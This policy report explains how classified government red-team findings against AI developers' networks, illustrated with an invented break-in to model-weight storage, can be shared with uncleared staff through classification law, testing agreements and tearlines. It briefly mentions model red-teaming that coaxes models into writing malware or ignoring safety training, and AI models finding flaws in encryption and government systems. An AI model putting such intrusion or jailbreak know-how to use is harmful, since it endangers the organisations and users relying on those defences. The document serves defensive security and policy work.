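# Sharing classified red-team findings with uncleared company security staff

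## What a classified red-team finding is and why company staff cannot simply read it

A red team is a group of specialists who attack an organisation's defences, with its permission, to find the weak points before a hostile attacker does. Private firms sell this service, and many large technology companies have their own teams. Governments also have red teams, mostly inside their intelligence and military cyber agencies. These teams can use things that private testers lack, such as unpublished ways into widely used software and intelligence about what foreign spies are attempting. When a government team tests a private company, its report may be classified, meaning that only people the government has approved may read it. The people who run the company's computers usually don't have this approval.

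Developers of the largest AI models have a particular reason to want this kind of test. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, has the model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, puts the top of the threat scale at a leading state's highest-priority operations, which involve up to a thousand people working over several years with a budget near $1 billion. Few commercial testers can imitate that, because they lack tradecraft, meaning the tools, techniques, access and intelligence that a government team uses to get in and wants to keep using.

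### One finding and its five parts

Suppose a developer agrees to let a government team try to reach its stored model weights. The team gets into the company's office network and finds a service account, which is a login used by a program rather than a person. An engineer created it two years ago for a copying job. Nobody deleted the account when the job ended, and it can still read the storage that holds the weights. One barrier separates the office network from that storage. The team gets past it with a tool that its agency has never disclosed and still uses against foreign targets. The team lists the weight files, copies out a harmless test file to prove that it could take data, and stops. The team had looked for old service accounts because its agency had intercepted a message in which a foreign spy service discussed them.

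A red-team finding is a weakness that an authorised team of mock attackers has shown to exist, together with the evidence and the route they took. The full report has five parts, and the developer and the agency care about different ones.

| Part | In the example | What the defender needs | What the agency wants to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness | A forgotten account that can still read the weights | All of it | Usually little |
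| Evidence | Timed records, the file list, the copied test file | Enough to believe the finding and check it against the company's own logs | Traces that would show how the tool behaves |
| Route | Office network, barrier, account, storage | Every point where a defender could have stopped the team | The one step that used the tool |
| Tool | The undisclosed way past the barrier | The fact that the barrier can fail, and what would limit the damage | Its existence, its workings and the product it defeats |
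| Intelligence | The intercepted message | Whether a real adversary is trying the same thing | Whose message it was and how the agency got it |

The weakness and the intelligence are fairly easy to separate. A defender can delete the account without learning about any intercept, and the agency can say "treat this as urgent" without explaining why. The official term for how an agency knows or does something is "sources and methods", and protecting them is a standard reason for keeping information secret.

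It is much harder to warn the developer without exposing the tool. If the agency mentions only the account, the developer deletes it and marks the problem as solved. The barrier is still as weak as before, but the engineers go on trusting it, and the next forgotten account behind it will be just as exposed. If the agency admits the barrier failed, a competent engineer can guess which product has an unknown flaw and may report it to the manufacturer. Once the manufacturer issues a fix, the agency loses the tool everywhere it was using it. Careful drafting can change how much the developer or the agency loses, but at least one of them will still lose something.

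Evidence causes a smaller problem of the same kind because some of it is already on the developer's computers. Whatever the agency withholds, the company's logs may show that a dormant two-year-old account became active in the middle of the night, and a good analyst could work backwards from that.

A finding can also be secret even if the red team used no secret tools. Banerjee and Aarne cite the precedent of Eligible Receiver 97, a classified American exercise held in 1997. A red team from the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and much of the government's cybersecurity, simulated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure using only public tools and off-the-shelf equipment. The weaknesses it found were themselves sensitive. Banerjee and Aarne want the results of AI tests classified on similar grounds, so that adversaries cannot use them to plan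 attacks. That is a good reason not to publish a finding, but a poor one for withholding it from the company's own engineers, who have to know about the weakness to fix it.

### Levels, compartments and need to know

American rules classify information by how much its disclosure could harm national security, though the legal test has other conditions too. The levels, from lowest to highest, are Confidential for information whose release could cause damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. A document takes the level of the most sensitive information in it. In the example, the paragraph about the forgotten account might not need classification on its own, but it is in a report that is Top Secret because it also includes a page on the tool.

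Agencies protect their most closely held material with compartments as well as classification levels. A compartment is a defined body of secret information with its own list of approved readers. Someone with Top Secret clearance who is not on the list may not read it. Much intelligence that would expose sources and methods is held in compartments as "sensitive compartmented information". Adding a person to the list is usually called "reading in". An official briefs the person on the rules, and the person signs an agreement to follow them.

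The approval, called a personnel clearance, is a government decision, made after a background investigation, that a person is eligible for classified information up to a stated level. To see particular information, a cleared person must also have a need to know, meaning that their work requires it.

Someone at a company may meet one of these two requirements but not the other, and the rules then bar them from reading the report. For example, a former general on the developer's board may have a Top Secret clearance but no need to know about service accounts, while the engineer who administers the weight storage has the greatest need to know but no clearance.

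### Why two readers cannot make the repair

Suppose only two of the forty people on the developer's security team have the right clearance and are on the compartment's access list. They read the report in an approved room, leave without notes, and then have to act on what they read.

Whoever manages logins will have to delete the account, and will want to check first that no live program still depends on it. The storage team has to look for other accounts with the same permission. Somebody should search two years of logs for signs that a real intruder used the account before the testers did, which is probably the most urgent job. The barrier may belong to an outside supplier. Each of these people will ask in writing what the problem is and how bad it is, because that is how engineering work is assigned and tracked.

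If the two readers answer with anything classified, whether in a repair ticket, a chat message or a prompt to an AI coding assistant on the company's ordinary network, they have made an unauthorised disclosure. They could lose their clearances or face prosecution, so they will tend to say too little. A colleague can delete an account without being told why, but a request to stop relying on a barrier is expensive to carry out, and colleagues will ask for the reason. The two readers cannot give the real reason outside the approved room, so a manager weighing the request against a product deadline has only their word to go on.

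Secrecy also removes the normal check on their judgement. If they misremember a detail or choose a fix that can be bypassed, the thirty-eight people best placed to notice have never seen the finding. When one of the two changes jobs, the company loses half of the people who know about it.

Clearing the whole team would take a long time, and some members could not be cleared at all, because the United States gives clearances only to its own citizens. A foreign national can at most get a narrow, exceptional permission, which does not reach Top Secret. AI developers recruit from all over the world, so a company that assigned repairs by citizenship could easily leave out the person who built the system. In a separate restriction based on nationality, the Trump administration ordered the developer Anthropic in June 2026 to prevent foreign nationals from using its two newest models, according to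 Finley (2026), *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* reports that by late August the administration had lifted restrictions that had cut off even parts of the NSA from one of those models.

### Where American policy stands

The more relevant of two documents that President Trump signed in June 2026 is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June. Section 4(c) gives the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days to "develop partnerships with willing private-sector companies" that would help secure the most advanced American AI. One named threat is malicious distillation, in which an outsider trains a copycat model on another model's answers. The agencies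 must develop these partnerships, but companies can choose whether to take part.

Their content is optional for everyone. Under section 4(c) they "may include" sharing threat intelligence, joint AI red-team exercises, help vetting staff, joint research, better physical and cyber security for data centres, and the kind of technical support defence contractors receive. The section does not cover who would own the results of an exercise, how secret they would be, or how a company's engineers would learn of them. A waiver clause elsewhere in the memorandum can keep some cooperation going with a company that has fallen out with the government.

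"AI red-team exercises" may not mean break-ins. In the AI industry, red-teaming commonly means testing a model, for instance by trying to coax it into writing malware or ignoring its safety training. Such a test would not examine a forgotten service account. Section 4(c)'s stated aim of securing the technology and the nearby mention of data centres suggest that the term also covers break-ins. So does the memorandum's definition of "AI security", which covers the whole "technology stack" down to servers and storage. But the White House text does not define a red-team exercise, so an agency could meet section 4(c) without testing a developer's network.

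The other document, the White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns models' ability to hack other people's computers. It directs officials to build a classified process for measuring that ability, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order's security conditions for that access protect the company's model while the government has it, but do not require the company to secure its own systems.

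The order directs officials to share the classified assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". This is the red-team problem on a smaller scale, since the government will know something secret about a company's product and must decide how much to tell the company. The order has no rule for deciding what is appropriate, and no provision for a developer whose staff lack clearances. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the voluntary testing framework was ready by early August.

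The 120-day period under NSPM-11 ended on 3 October 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 30 September that six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms and others. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) noted that the plan had no visible role for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency that leads on cyber defence for critical infrastructure. Neither the accord nor the force was an announced programme for testing developers' defences.

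The odd name comes from an order that Trump signed on 29 September. The order replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December. Two offices that matter for red-team findings have new names because of the order.

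- The NSA's AI Security Center, through which the agency is to carry out section 4(c), is now the Super Intelligence Security Center. Its stated purpose, on the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page, is to promote secure AI in national security systems and the defence industry. A commercial developer's weight storage does not obviously fall under either heading.
- The Commerce Department's testing centre began as the AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Its latest title, on the NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, is longer still. CAISI is meant to be industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial systems, yet NSPM-11 gives the Commerce Department no task at all, as Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* pointed out.

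Both new names appear in a 20 October release from the NSA (2026), which announced joint guidance on AI agents that take harmful actions their users did not intend. The guidance is public, but it offers general practices and does not report security flaws at a particular company.

As of early December 2026, no public account describes a government team testing an AI developer's own defences. Such tests may have taken place, but NSPM-11 called for a classified annex, and neither side would have much reason to publicise a successful break-in. The known contacts concern models. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, spoke of many conversations with the leading developers, but Defense One's account focused on the agency's wish for access to their models. On 6 December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likened the agency's private dealings with the laboratories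 to "a secret regulatory regime". *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) summarises those dealings as oversight of unreleased models.

The closest public example involved tests of the government's own defences rather than a company's. An unnamed official told Finley that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had used the company's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in highly sensitive government systems, and that it had identified some within hours. Senator Mark Warner had gone further at a hearing, saying that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems", but the official said that finding a weakness within hours does not mean exploiting it in that time.

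A test like the one in the invented example has so far only been proposed. Banerjee and Aarne would have intelligence-agency teams try to reach developers' training data, computing clusters and development pipelines, while private security firms separately try to corrupt the models. They would start with one or two volunteers, add two or three more in the second year, and perhaps make the tests mandatory in the third for developers with large federal contracts or a critical-infrastructure designation. The results would be classified, but all the participating companies would receive anonymised lessons. Banerjee and Aarne don't specify how engineers at a company that failed the test would learn which account to delete.

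## Who owns a finding and what makes it classified

Banerjee and Aarne's proposal to classify the results of government tests assumes that the law allows it. The law does allow it for most of a typical report, but facts about the company's own network are a harder case. The company needs these facts most and could have discovered them without help.

The legal test is in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets the general American rules for classification. The order is still in force: ISOO (2026), the Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives, cited it in August 2026 as the authority for new appeal procedures. An official may classify information only if all of these conditions hold:

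- The official has "original classification authority", a power that comes from the President or from a written delegation.
- The government owns the information, produced it, had someone else produce it, or controls it.
- The information concerns one of eight listed subjects. They include intelligence activities, sources, methods and cryptology, and also the vulnerabilities of systems or infrastructure "relating to the national security".
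- The official reasonably expects that disclosure would damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

### Applying the test to the five parts

Most members of a red team have no authority to classify anything. They follow a classification guide, in which an authorised official has listed what information about a subject is classified, at what level and for how long. The official may therefore have decided whether account names are classified before anyone knew the forgotten account existed. A company that wants its engineers to use the results should ask, before the test begins, what the guide covers.

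| Part | Does the government own or control it? | Listed subject | Damage an official could describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness | The team's description, yes; the company's own records, no | Vulnerabilities of systems | A foreign service could steal the weights while the account exists |
| Evidence | The team's notes and copies, yes; the company's logs, no | Vulnerabilities, or methods if a trace points to the tool | Slight, apart from traces of the tool |
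| Route | The team's description, yes | Vulnerabilities and methods | A foreign service could follow the same path or work out the tool |
| Tool | Yes | Intelligence methods | The agency loses its way into foreign targets |
| Intelligence | Yes | Intelligence sources and methods | The foreign service changes how it communicates |

The tool and the intercepted message clearly meet the test. The weakness is less clear because the storage belongs to a private company, but an official could argue that it qualifies too. The order does not limit the subject to government systems, and NSPM-11 treats protecting advanced American AI as a matter of national security.

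Disclosing the weakness does only temporary damage, though, because once the company has deleted the account, a description of it is of little use to a thief. The order requires the classifying official to set a date or event for declassification at the outset, and for that paragraph the obvious event is the company's confirmation of the repair. If the official can't settle on an earlier date, the usual period is ten years, which can stretch to 25. Applying the ten-year default here would keep the paragraph classified after the account was gone.

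Several other rules in the order favour openness. An official with significant doubt about the need to classify something must leave it unclassified, and one with doubt about the level must choose the lower. Nobody may classify information to hide a violation of law or an administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. If the red team accidentally knocked the developer's service offline, the agency could not classify the report to hide the accident. It also could not classify the report because the developer would rather its customers didn't know about the account.

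Officials may also classify a compilation of harmless facts if the combination reveals something the separate facts do not. A list of weaknesses at five developers might show that all five rely on the same barrier, even though no entry mentions the other developers. This rule could limit the anonymised lessons that Banerjee and Aarne want companies to receive.

A company has few ways to contest a classification quickly. The order encourages people with authorised access to challenge markings they think are wrong, and it forbids retribution against them. In the example, only the two cleared readers could do this, not the thirty-eight colleagues who need the information. Members of the public can instead request a declassification review. If the agency has not decided within a year, the requester may appeal to an interagency panel, but under the rules in the ISOO notice, the panel can send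 the case back and give the agency another year. A company cannot leave its weights exposed for that long. An agency should not classify in cases of real doubt, but the company cannot enforce that provision in court.

### A fact that both sides can discover

Suppose an engineer at the developer had found the forgotten service account in a routine review a week before the test and recorded it in a spreadsheet. The agency may still classify the paragraph its team later writes about that account. The order does not cover the engineer's spreadsheet, because the government did not produce it and does not own or control it. The order's definition of "information" includes the same limit. The same sentence can therefore be classified in the agency's report and unclassified in the engineer's spreadsheet.

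The government can therefore classify what its team writes and tells people, but it can't use the order to make the company's own knowledge secret. This protects the company, but it is hard to apply once someone has read the report. One of the two cleared readers might leave the approved room, open the logs and find the account. The logs belong to the company, but the reason for looking at that one account among thousands came from the report, so pointing a colleague to it would pass on the classified fact.

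A company can avoid much of this trouble by completing and dating a full review of its service accounts before the briefing. It will then have a record that was clearly made without the agency's information. An even simpler solution is for the agency to agree in advance that account names are unclassified.

The order's penalties apply to government staff and to the government's contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. The penalties do not apply to an engineer whose company has no such tie. But the Espionage Act is a separate criminal law, and it protects information relating to the national defence whether or not an official has classified it.

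Congress has made exceptions to the ownership condition. Atomic energy law has its own category of secret, which the order does not affect. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government issue secrecy orders that stop inventors from disclosing what is in their patent applications. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* page, the government can do this even when a private person or company owns the whole invention and received no public support. The government had 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024.

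Few secrecy orders fall on independent inventors. Patent office figures compiled by the Federation of American Scientists show 25 new orders on private inventors in fiscal 2023 and none in fiscal 2024, when the government imposed 356 new orders in total. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, questions whether the Constitution permits orders on private inventors, who have no warning that their work might be a threat. The Invention Secrecy Act applies to patent applications, and red-team findings such as a forgotten service account are not the subject of any.

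A President could also replace the 2009 order and drop the ownership condition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information*, the Supreme Court has never directly addressed how far Congress may constrain the executive branch in this area. An order without that condition would also raise the separate question of whether the Constitution lets the government silence people who never accepted a secret from it.

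### The cryptography dispute of late 2026

That question became practical when AI models got good at finding flaws in encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company had independently found flaws in some of the encryption used on the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so the remedy is to move to "post-quantum" algorithms, which use different mathematics and were designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had reported the flaws to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

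A day later Reuters reported that the NSA was considering much tighter control of AI-powered cryptography work. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), the version Geo News ran, cites two anonymous sources on the proposals. People in the AI industry would need American clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would see significant code-breaking findings first, and commercial users would face limits on using AI to find weaknesses. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. One source said that some non-American cryptographers might be barred from reading their own work once it was classified.

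Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. Oreskovic (2026), in *The NSA looks to tighten its grip on AI companies and research*, asked whether enforcement would fall to a spy agency that much of the industry distrusts or to a more conventional regulator. A compulsory first look would also go further than the June executive order, under which early access to models is voluntary. The order set 30 days for that access, down from 90 in earlier drafts, Washington Technology reported in *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

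The findings easily meet two of the 2009 order's conditions for classification. Cryptology is a listed subject, and an official could readily describe the damage from a stolen code-breaking method. Ownership is the obstacle, because company researchers found the weaknesses with company models. The NSA can classify the copy it received and anything its own mathematicians add. The order does not cover a researcher's original notes unless the researcher did the work for the government or the government has gained control of it, for instance through a contract.

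So the foreign cryptographers' fear is reasonable, but the order alone would not make it come true. The government would also need a contract or other agreement with the company, a different legal power, or a very broad reading of "control". A company might find it hard to refuse such an agreement. VandeHei reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and a developer waiting for such a decision has a reason to stay on good terms with the agency.

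The argument for the measures begins with the harm a code-breaking method would do to everyone who relies on the weakened algorithm. They can't all replace it quickly. Even after bringing the date forward by several years, Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. A thief who got the method before then could do a lot with it. VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the work, and noted that the companies police their own security. He also argued that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to handle a sudden encryption crisis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported a government role, saying on a podcast that officials were right to decide "who sees what when".

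Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. He also distrusts the NSA's dual role of breaking codes and protecting American systems. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, quotes him as saying that one never knows "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots".

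Secrecy can also harm defenders. Two days before the Reuters story, Soghoian (2026) wrote in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understood it, the experts who knew the details were sworn to secrecy. Everyone else had to plan from hints. He worried that panic would push organisations into a rushed migration, which would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems offline.

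His point about mathematics is much stronger against a long halt than against a short delay. One of Reuters's sources cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If that is right, secrecy might protect a method for about three months. That could be long enough for the most urgent upgrades, but probably not for the whole migration. The same source said Anthropic had already lost nearly two months of research because of the pause.

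A weakness in one company's network is easier to keep secret. A foreign laboratory can't work out from first principles that a forgotten account exists, and the company can remove the account without waiting for the rest of the internet to act. But Soghoian's doubt about the sword and the shield applies just as much when the NSA's own team is inside a developer's network, so the developer would be unwise to let that team in without written terms.

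### What a testing agreement should settle

A clause giving the government ownership of the report has little effect. Under American law, federal employees' official writing has no domestic copyright, so the agency could not use copyright to stop the company from repeating an unclassified sentence. It's more useful to assign ownership of the contents separately. The agency keeps its tool and its intelligence, and the company keeps its logs, settings and data, including any copies the red team has taken. The company may freely use the description of the weakness, except for passages the agency has marked as classified.

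The agreement can then list the kinds of facts the agency expects to leave unclassified, such as account names, permissions, log times and the machines the red team touched. If an official later decides that one of these facts must be classified, the agency should have to explain the change and offer wording the engineers can use. The company also needs permission to share the facts outside its security team, because the supplier of the barrier has to be told some of them, and an insurer or auditor may need to be told too.

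A testing agreement should exclude from its secrecy terms anything the company already knew or later learns independently, as commercial confidentiality agreements usually do. Without that exclusion, a broad promise of secrecy could take away the freedom that the 2009 order leaves the company.

The company will want to know who else in government may use the results. The testing agency can promise not to volunteer the report to regulators, but it can't bind an independent regulator that hasn't signed the agreement or stop that regulator from learning the same facts elsewhere. It can promise even less about crimes, because Executive Order 12333, which governs American intelligence activities, requires intelligence agencies to report certain possible federal crimes to the Attorney General. If the team found an employee selling customer data, it might have to report that.

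There is a good argument for keeping the report from regulators, because a company that expects a fine will decline a voluntary test or keep the testers away from its worst systems. But complete immunity would let a negligent company protect itself by inviting the government to test it. A sensible compromise is to bar regulators from using the report but let them investigate the underlying facts by their usual means.

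The agreement needs a separate clause on what the team may keep. By the end of the example, the team holds a map of the network, a list of weight files and perhaps working passwords. The agreement can require the team to return or destroy copied data by a fixed date and to confirm that it has done so. The agency can't promise to destroy its own report on request, because federal agencies may destroy official records only under schedules that the National Archives has approved. The company should assume that the report will survive for years, and should change any password or key that appears in it. The company should also have a written ban on using the access for anything except the test, because an AI developer holds the private conversations of a great many foreigners and the NSA's main business is foreign intelligence.

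### When the law forces disclosure

An agreement between the company and the agency does not bind a journalist, a court or an investor. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, subject to nine exemptions, the first of which covers classified information. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* shows that the information must be "in fact properly classified", so a classification stamp alone isn't enough.

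Engineers can use only an unclassified version of the finding, but FOIA Exemption 1 doesn't protect that version. The agency would have to rely on something else, such as Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone outside it. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that such information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Including that assurance in the testing agreement would help most with the logs and diagrams that the company hands over. The agency would have more trouble showing that it "obtained" its own team's conclusions from the company.

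Exemption 3 of the US Freedom of Information Act covers information that another statute protects, and one such statute protects information about the NSA's activities. Britain's Freedom of Information Act does not apply to GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, and other public bodies may withhold whatever GCHQ has supplied to them.

An American company can get stronger protection for some of what it shares through the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme, which Congress created in 2002. The company voluntarily gives the Department of Homeland Security non-public information about the security of critical infrastructure and asks for protection. If the department accepts the request, the information is exempt from federal and state disclosure laws. Government bodies and private litigants can't use it directly in a civil case without the company's written consent, as long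 as the company submitted it in good faith. Criminal investigators and Congress can still receive it.

The programme fits the example poorly. It protects information submitted to Homeland Security, but the testers come from the NSA, so the company would have to write and submit its own description of the weakness. The company would also have to show that storing model weights counts as critical infrastructure or supports it. The protection doesn't cover the company's own files, so a litigant who can't use the submitted copy may still demand the emails and repair tickets about the same account.

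Such demands come in discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant documents. For example, after a 2019 data breach at the bank Capital One, the bank's outside lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. The bank argued that Mandiant's report was "work product", material prepared for litigation, which the other side usually can't see. In 2020, a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to the customers suing it, and a district judge upheld the order.

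The bank lost because it would have commissioned a similar report without any lawsuit. It already had a contract with Mandiant for much the same service. The bank had also given the report to about fifty employees, four regulators and its accountant, which suggested that the report served ordinary business purposes. A red-team report would be even harder to protect this way, since its purpose is to improve security and there may be no lawsuit expected. The more that engineers use it for repairs, the less it looks like a lawyer's document. A company can ask its lawyers for separate legal advice about the finding, but it should expect to hand over the repair records.

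The government can invoke the state secrets privilege over the classified report, which allows a court to keep evidence out of a case when disclosure would endanger national security. Only the government can assert the privilege, so the company can't count on it to keep the report out of court. If the government does assert it, the company might be unable to use a passage that would help its own defence.

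Companies listed on an American stock exchange also have duties to investors. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires them to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The rule defines an incident as an unauthorised occurrence, so a test that the company has permitted does not qualify. But if the engineers search two years of logs and discover that a real intruder used the forgotten account before the testers did, that is an incident, and the company must decide without unreasonable delay whether it is material. The lawyers and executives who decide may have no clearance, even if the best evidence of the intruder's identity is in the classified report.

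The company would not have to publish technical details that would hamper its response, and a separate rule keeps classified information out of securities filings. The Attorney General can also delay the announcement by telling the Commission in writing that announcing it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and a second can add 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances involving national security, another 60 days are available, after which the Commission would have to grant any more time. These delays total up to four months, which is enough time to delete an account, but replacing the barrier across a large network could easily take longer.

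## Writing a version that uncleared staff can use

The two cleared readers in the example are not allowed to tell their thirty-eight colleagues what they have read, but the agency can write a version for all forty. Intelligence agencies' standard form for this is the tearline, a part of a report written for release at a lower classification than the rest. The name comes from paper reports that had the classified text at the top and a version without the sources and methods below a line or fold, so that the reader could tear off the bottom part and pass it on.

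### What the rules on tearlines require

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress wanted intelligence about terrorism to reach local police. *Beyond Connecting the Dots*, a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Homeland Security, found that the first promises to do this achieved little. In March 2003 the Attorney General, the Director of Central Intelligence and the Secretary of Homeland Security agreed to produce tearlines for state, local and private-sector officials, but they set no rules for what to remove or how to write the rest. Until there were rules, Homeland Security was to request releasable versions one document at a time. The committee staff found that this was still happening more than two years later.

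In 2004 Congress told the President to issue guidelines for sharing information in its "most shareable form", and gave tearlines as the example. That provision, now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, is part of a scheme for sharing information about terrorism and homeland security. It would not require anyone to write a tearline for an AI developer.

The working rules date from September 2012. They are in Intelligence Community Directive 209, ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued to all the American intelligence agencies. Its main requirements are these:

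- Agencies generally issue reports that contain threat information with a tearline already attached. For most such reports that readers may not pass on without the author agency's consent, a tearline is compulsory.
- The facts and judgements in the tearline must be consistent with the full report.
- The writer must aim for the broadest readership that the protection of sources and methods allows.
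- If a tearline is missing or leaves out something useful, another agency can ask for one. It should generally get an answer within seven days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the United States, including its critical infrastructure.
- An agency that refuses must give its reasons. The requester can appeal to the head of that agency, and the Director of National Intelligence can settle what remains.

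This directive by itself is unlikely to help a developer much. It requires only that a tearline be at a lower classification "when possible", so a Top Secret report may come with a Secret tearline, which is no use to an engineer without a clearance. It requires an unclassified tearline only for unevaluated threat reports that identify a particular American person, place, target or method of attack. Grossman (2016), who had briefed Pentagon officials for the Defense Intelligence Agency, called wholly unclassified tearlines "unexplored terrain" in *Keeping Up with the Policymakers*.

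The duty also concerns information about threats. The intercepted message in the example qualifies, but the forgotten account is a weakness, and the directive does not mention red-team tests. Agencies may leave out counterintelligence and compartmented information, and that exemption could cover both the message and the tool. The request procedure is for intelligence agencies, so the developer would have to persuade one, perhaps the FBI, to ask on its behalf. A clause in the testing agreement that promises an unclassified tearline with every report would be more useful to the developer than the directive.

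The agency that wrote the report approves the tearline. Other agencies may suggest wording, but they can't use it without that approval. A red team member who writes a paragraph entirely from unclassified facts isn't declassifying anything. If the paragraph needs a classified fact, someone with declassification authority has to declassify it first. Under the Obama administration's 2009 order, that authority belongs to the official who classified the fact, that official's successor or supervisor, or someone with a written delegation.

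### Marking each paragraph separately

The tearline is easier to write because a separate rule requires American agencies to mark each portion of a classified document, usually each paragraph, with its own level: (TS) for Top Secret, (S) for Secret, (C) for Confidential and (U) for unclassified. The rule, in the eCFR's *Subpart C—Identification and Markings*, also covers titles, tables, charts and bullet points. A secret bullet point can raise the level of the whole document, but it doesn't raise the level of the paragraph it belongs to.

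This helps only if the author keeps secret and harmless facts apart. The sentence "The team crossed the gateway with an undisclosed tool and logged in as an old service account" is Top Secret as a whole. If the author splits it into two sentences in separate paragraphs, the one about the account can be unclassified. An author who expects to write a tearline will draft the full report this way from the start. The 2009 order also tells authors, whenever practicable, to put small amounts of classified material in an addendum or to prepare a product at the lowest level possible.

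A (U) mark does not by itself give permission to share a paragraph. Under the rule on compilations, a document can be classified even if every paragraph is marked (U). The author must then include instructions on when the paragraphs are classified together and when they are not. An engineer who receives three (U) paragraphs cut from a longer report needs to know that somebody has checked whether those three are classified as a set.

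### With the report or afterwards

An agency can write the tearline along with the report, or wait until somebody asks and then sanitise the finished report by removing or rewording whatever would reveal sources and methods. The problem with waiting is that the engineers who need the information don't know the report exists. The two cleared readers would have to notice what their colleagues lack and ask for it, without telling those colleagues why.

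Getting an unclassified version can also be slow. Grossman describes an intelligence briefer who tried for several weeks and failed to get unclassified talking points for a Cabinet-level official. The official ended up making notes on a napkin before meeting a foreign counterpart. Grossman also warns that officials without an approved text tend to "talk around" the secret in ordinary email and risk giving it away. The developer's two readers would face the same temptation whenever a colleague asked them a question.

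Red teams have a technical reason to write a report's tearline early. While the test is running, the team still has its access and can check whether a well-known technique would have reached the same storage, or collect evidence that is safe to show. It can no longer do so after the company has closed the account and the team has left.

The one advantage of a later version is that the engineers' questions can shape it. The directive tells writers and requesters to work on the wording together before publication, but the red team can't foresee everything a storage engineer will want to know. The agency should therefore deliver a tearline with the report and name an official to give unclassified answers to written questions.

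An engineer with both a clearance and experience running large storage systems could help a red team improve the first draft. The House committee staff admired a similar arrangement at Britain's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre in the mid-2000s, where police officers with clearances worked alongside the intelligence analysts. The officers knew what their colleagues on patrol could use, and helped turn secret reports into something suitable for them.

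### A procedure for taking out the secret

No public American rule explains how to sanitise a red-team finding. The following order of work suits the example.

1. **List the facts.** Break the report into statements short enough to release or withhold one at a time.
2. **Mark the facts that reveal a method.** Include those that would do so only when someone compares them with the company's own logs.
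3. **Describe the weakness as a property of the company's system.** "This account can read the weight storage" is true whoever discovered it. "We reached the storage through this account" makes the reader ask how.
4. **Replace the secret step with a public technique that reaches the same place**, if one exists.
5. **Give the repair and a test that would show it worked.** The company can't repeat the secret attack, so the test has to check the property described in step 3.
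6. **Ask an independent reader to work out the method.** The reader should have a clearance, since a correct guess would be a secret, but should know nothing about the test. If the guess is right, the writer goes back to step 2.

Step 4 needs the most care. Suppose that an intruder could also get through the gateway (the barrier in the example) by stealing an administrator's login session. Session theft is common and well documented, so mentioning it reveals nothing. If the team has checked that a stolen session would give an intruder access to the weight storage, it may say so, but it must not claim that it got in that way, because the directive doesn't allow a tearline to contradict the report.

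However, this substitute would prompt the wrong repair. The company would respond to session theft by giving its administrators stronger login keys, which would leave the gateway's undisclosed flaw as useful to an intruder as before. A good substitute has to prompt the same repair as the secret step, as well as get the intruder to the same place.

Private testers use a method that fits better, called an "assumed breach" test. They start from a machine inside the network, on the assumption that some intruder will eventually get that far. The tearline can likewise start on the storage side of the gateway and omit how anyone got there. The natural repair is then to make the storage safe even when the gateway fails.

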